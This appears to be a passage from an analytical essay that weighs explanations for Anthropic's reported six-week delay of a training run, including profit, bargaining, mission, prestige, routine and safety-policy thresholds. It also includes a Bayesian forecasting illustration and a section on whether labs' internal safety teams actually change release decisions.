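Profit-seeking explains more than it may seem to. During a pause in training, Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Even holding back newer models could be profitable in the long run if a disaster would bring lawsuits. But if an analyst counts every future benefit of a good reputation as profit, this explanation becomes as hard to refute as the ones it was supposed to replace.

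The bargaining account is hard to test without knowing what each group inside the lab wanted. If investors had wanted no delay and safety staff had wanted three months, six weeks would look like a compromise, but so would four weeks or eight. Lotz mentions a dispute at Anthropic over reports that some employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems, an idea that Amodei rejected. That dispute is about where AI should lead, and it doesn't show who wanted to postpone the training run.

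A document from June gives some support to the mission account. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. A forecaster relying on that report would not have expected Anthropic to delay alone, even briefly. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause discussed in June, so the company may have considered it a different kind of decision.

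Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model it held back from February to June, counts against prestige as the main motive. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei did not say until an essay in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. A company that delayed models mainly to win admiration would have wanted people to know sooner, so prestige explains the essay better than the delay.

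An explanation based on routine is consistent with how Anthropic is using the delay, which includes moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems that better protect model weights. Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted the delay is evidence that it wasn't simply a reaction to failure. This evidence isn't decisive, because a chief executive has reason to describe any precaution as planned ahead, and the summer's incidents had already led Anthropic to strengthen its controls.

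A rule set in advance might also have contributed to the delay. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If the company reached the same conclusion before it decided to delay, internal records should show it. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to the policy.

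These facts should change a forecaster's view only a little. Suppose she thought it equally likely that Anthropic cared only about profit or that it also cared about safety for its own sake, and judged such a delay 40% likely in the first case and 60% likely in the second. After the announcement, she should put the chance of the second at 60%. A costlier decision would be stronger evidence. If Anthropic had withdrawn its best-selling model for six weeks just before its listing, she might have judged this 2% likely in the first case and 20% likely in the second, and should then have raised her estimate from 50% to 91%.

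### Do safety groups change what labs do?

Some critics think that labs' internal safety groups don't affect what the companies do. In their view, safety staff publish research and reassure the public, while commercial pressure determines which models the company builds and when. One of their best examples is OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its superalignment team, which it had set up to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic devoted 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety during a sample week in July 2026.

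The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a small counterexample. In February 2025, shortly before the model went on sale, members of Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own releases. He ordered more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

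The staff changed the release date but left the product much the same. They still had real influence if worse test results would have led to a longer delay, as Anthropic's policy at the time required. But Krasner could point out that the staff got their tests because Amodei agreed with them. The case shows a chief executive listening to his safety staff, which a single-player model can represent as a player receiving new information.

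To show that a safety group has independent power, an analyst would need a case in which the group wanted a delay, the chief executive didn't, and the delay happened anyway. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has the formal power to impose such a delay. It would be similar evidence if Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer refused to approve a model that Amodei wanted to release. If such disagreements stay private, outsiders will see only the release date and may wrongly conclude that nobody at the lab disagreed.

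How Anthropic's delay ends could be more informative than its announcement. Suppose a rival releases a much stronger model in December and Anthropic's safety work is still unfinished in January. A company that cares mainly about its commercial position would probably begin pretraining anyway, and one following Cyert and March's pattern might move staff back from safety to catch up. If Anthropic waited, that would support the mission account, especially if investors had publicly pressed it to start. But outsiders could conclude this only if someone with access to the company told them the work was unfinished.
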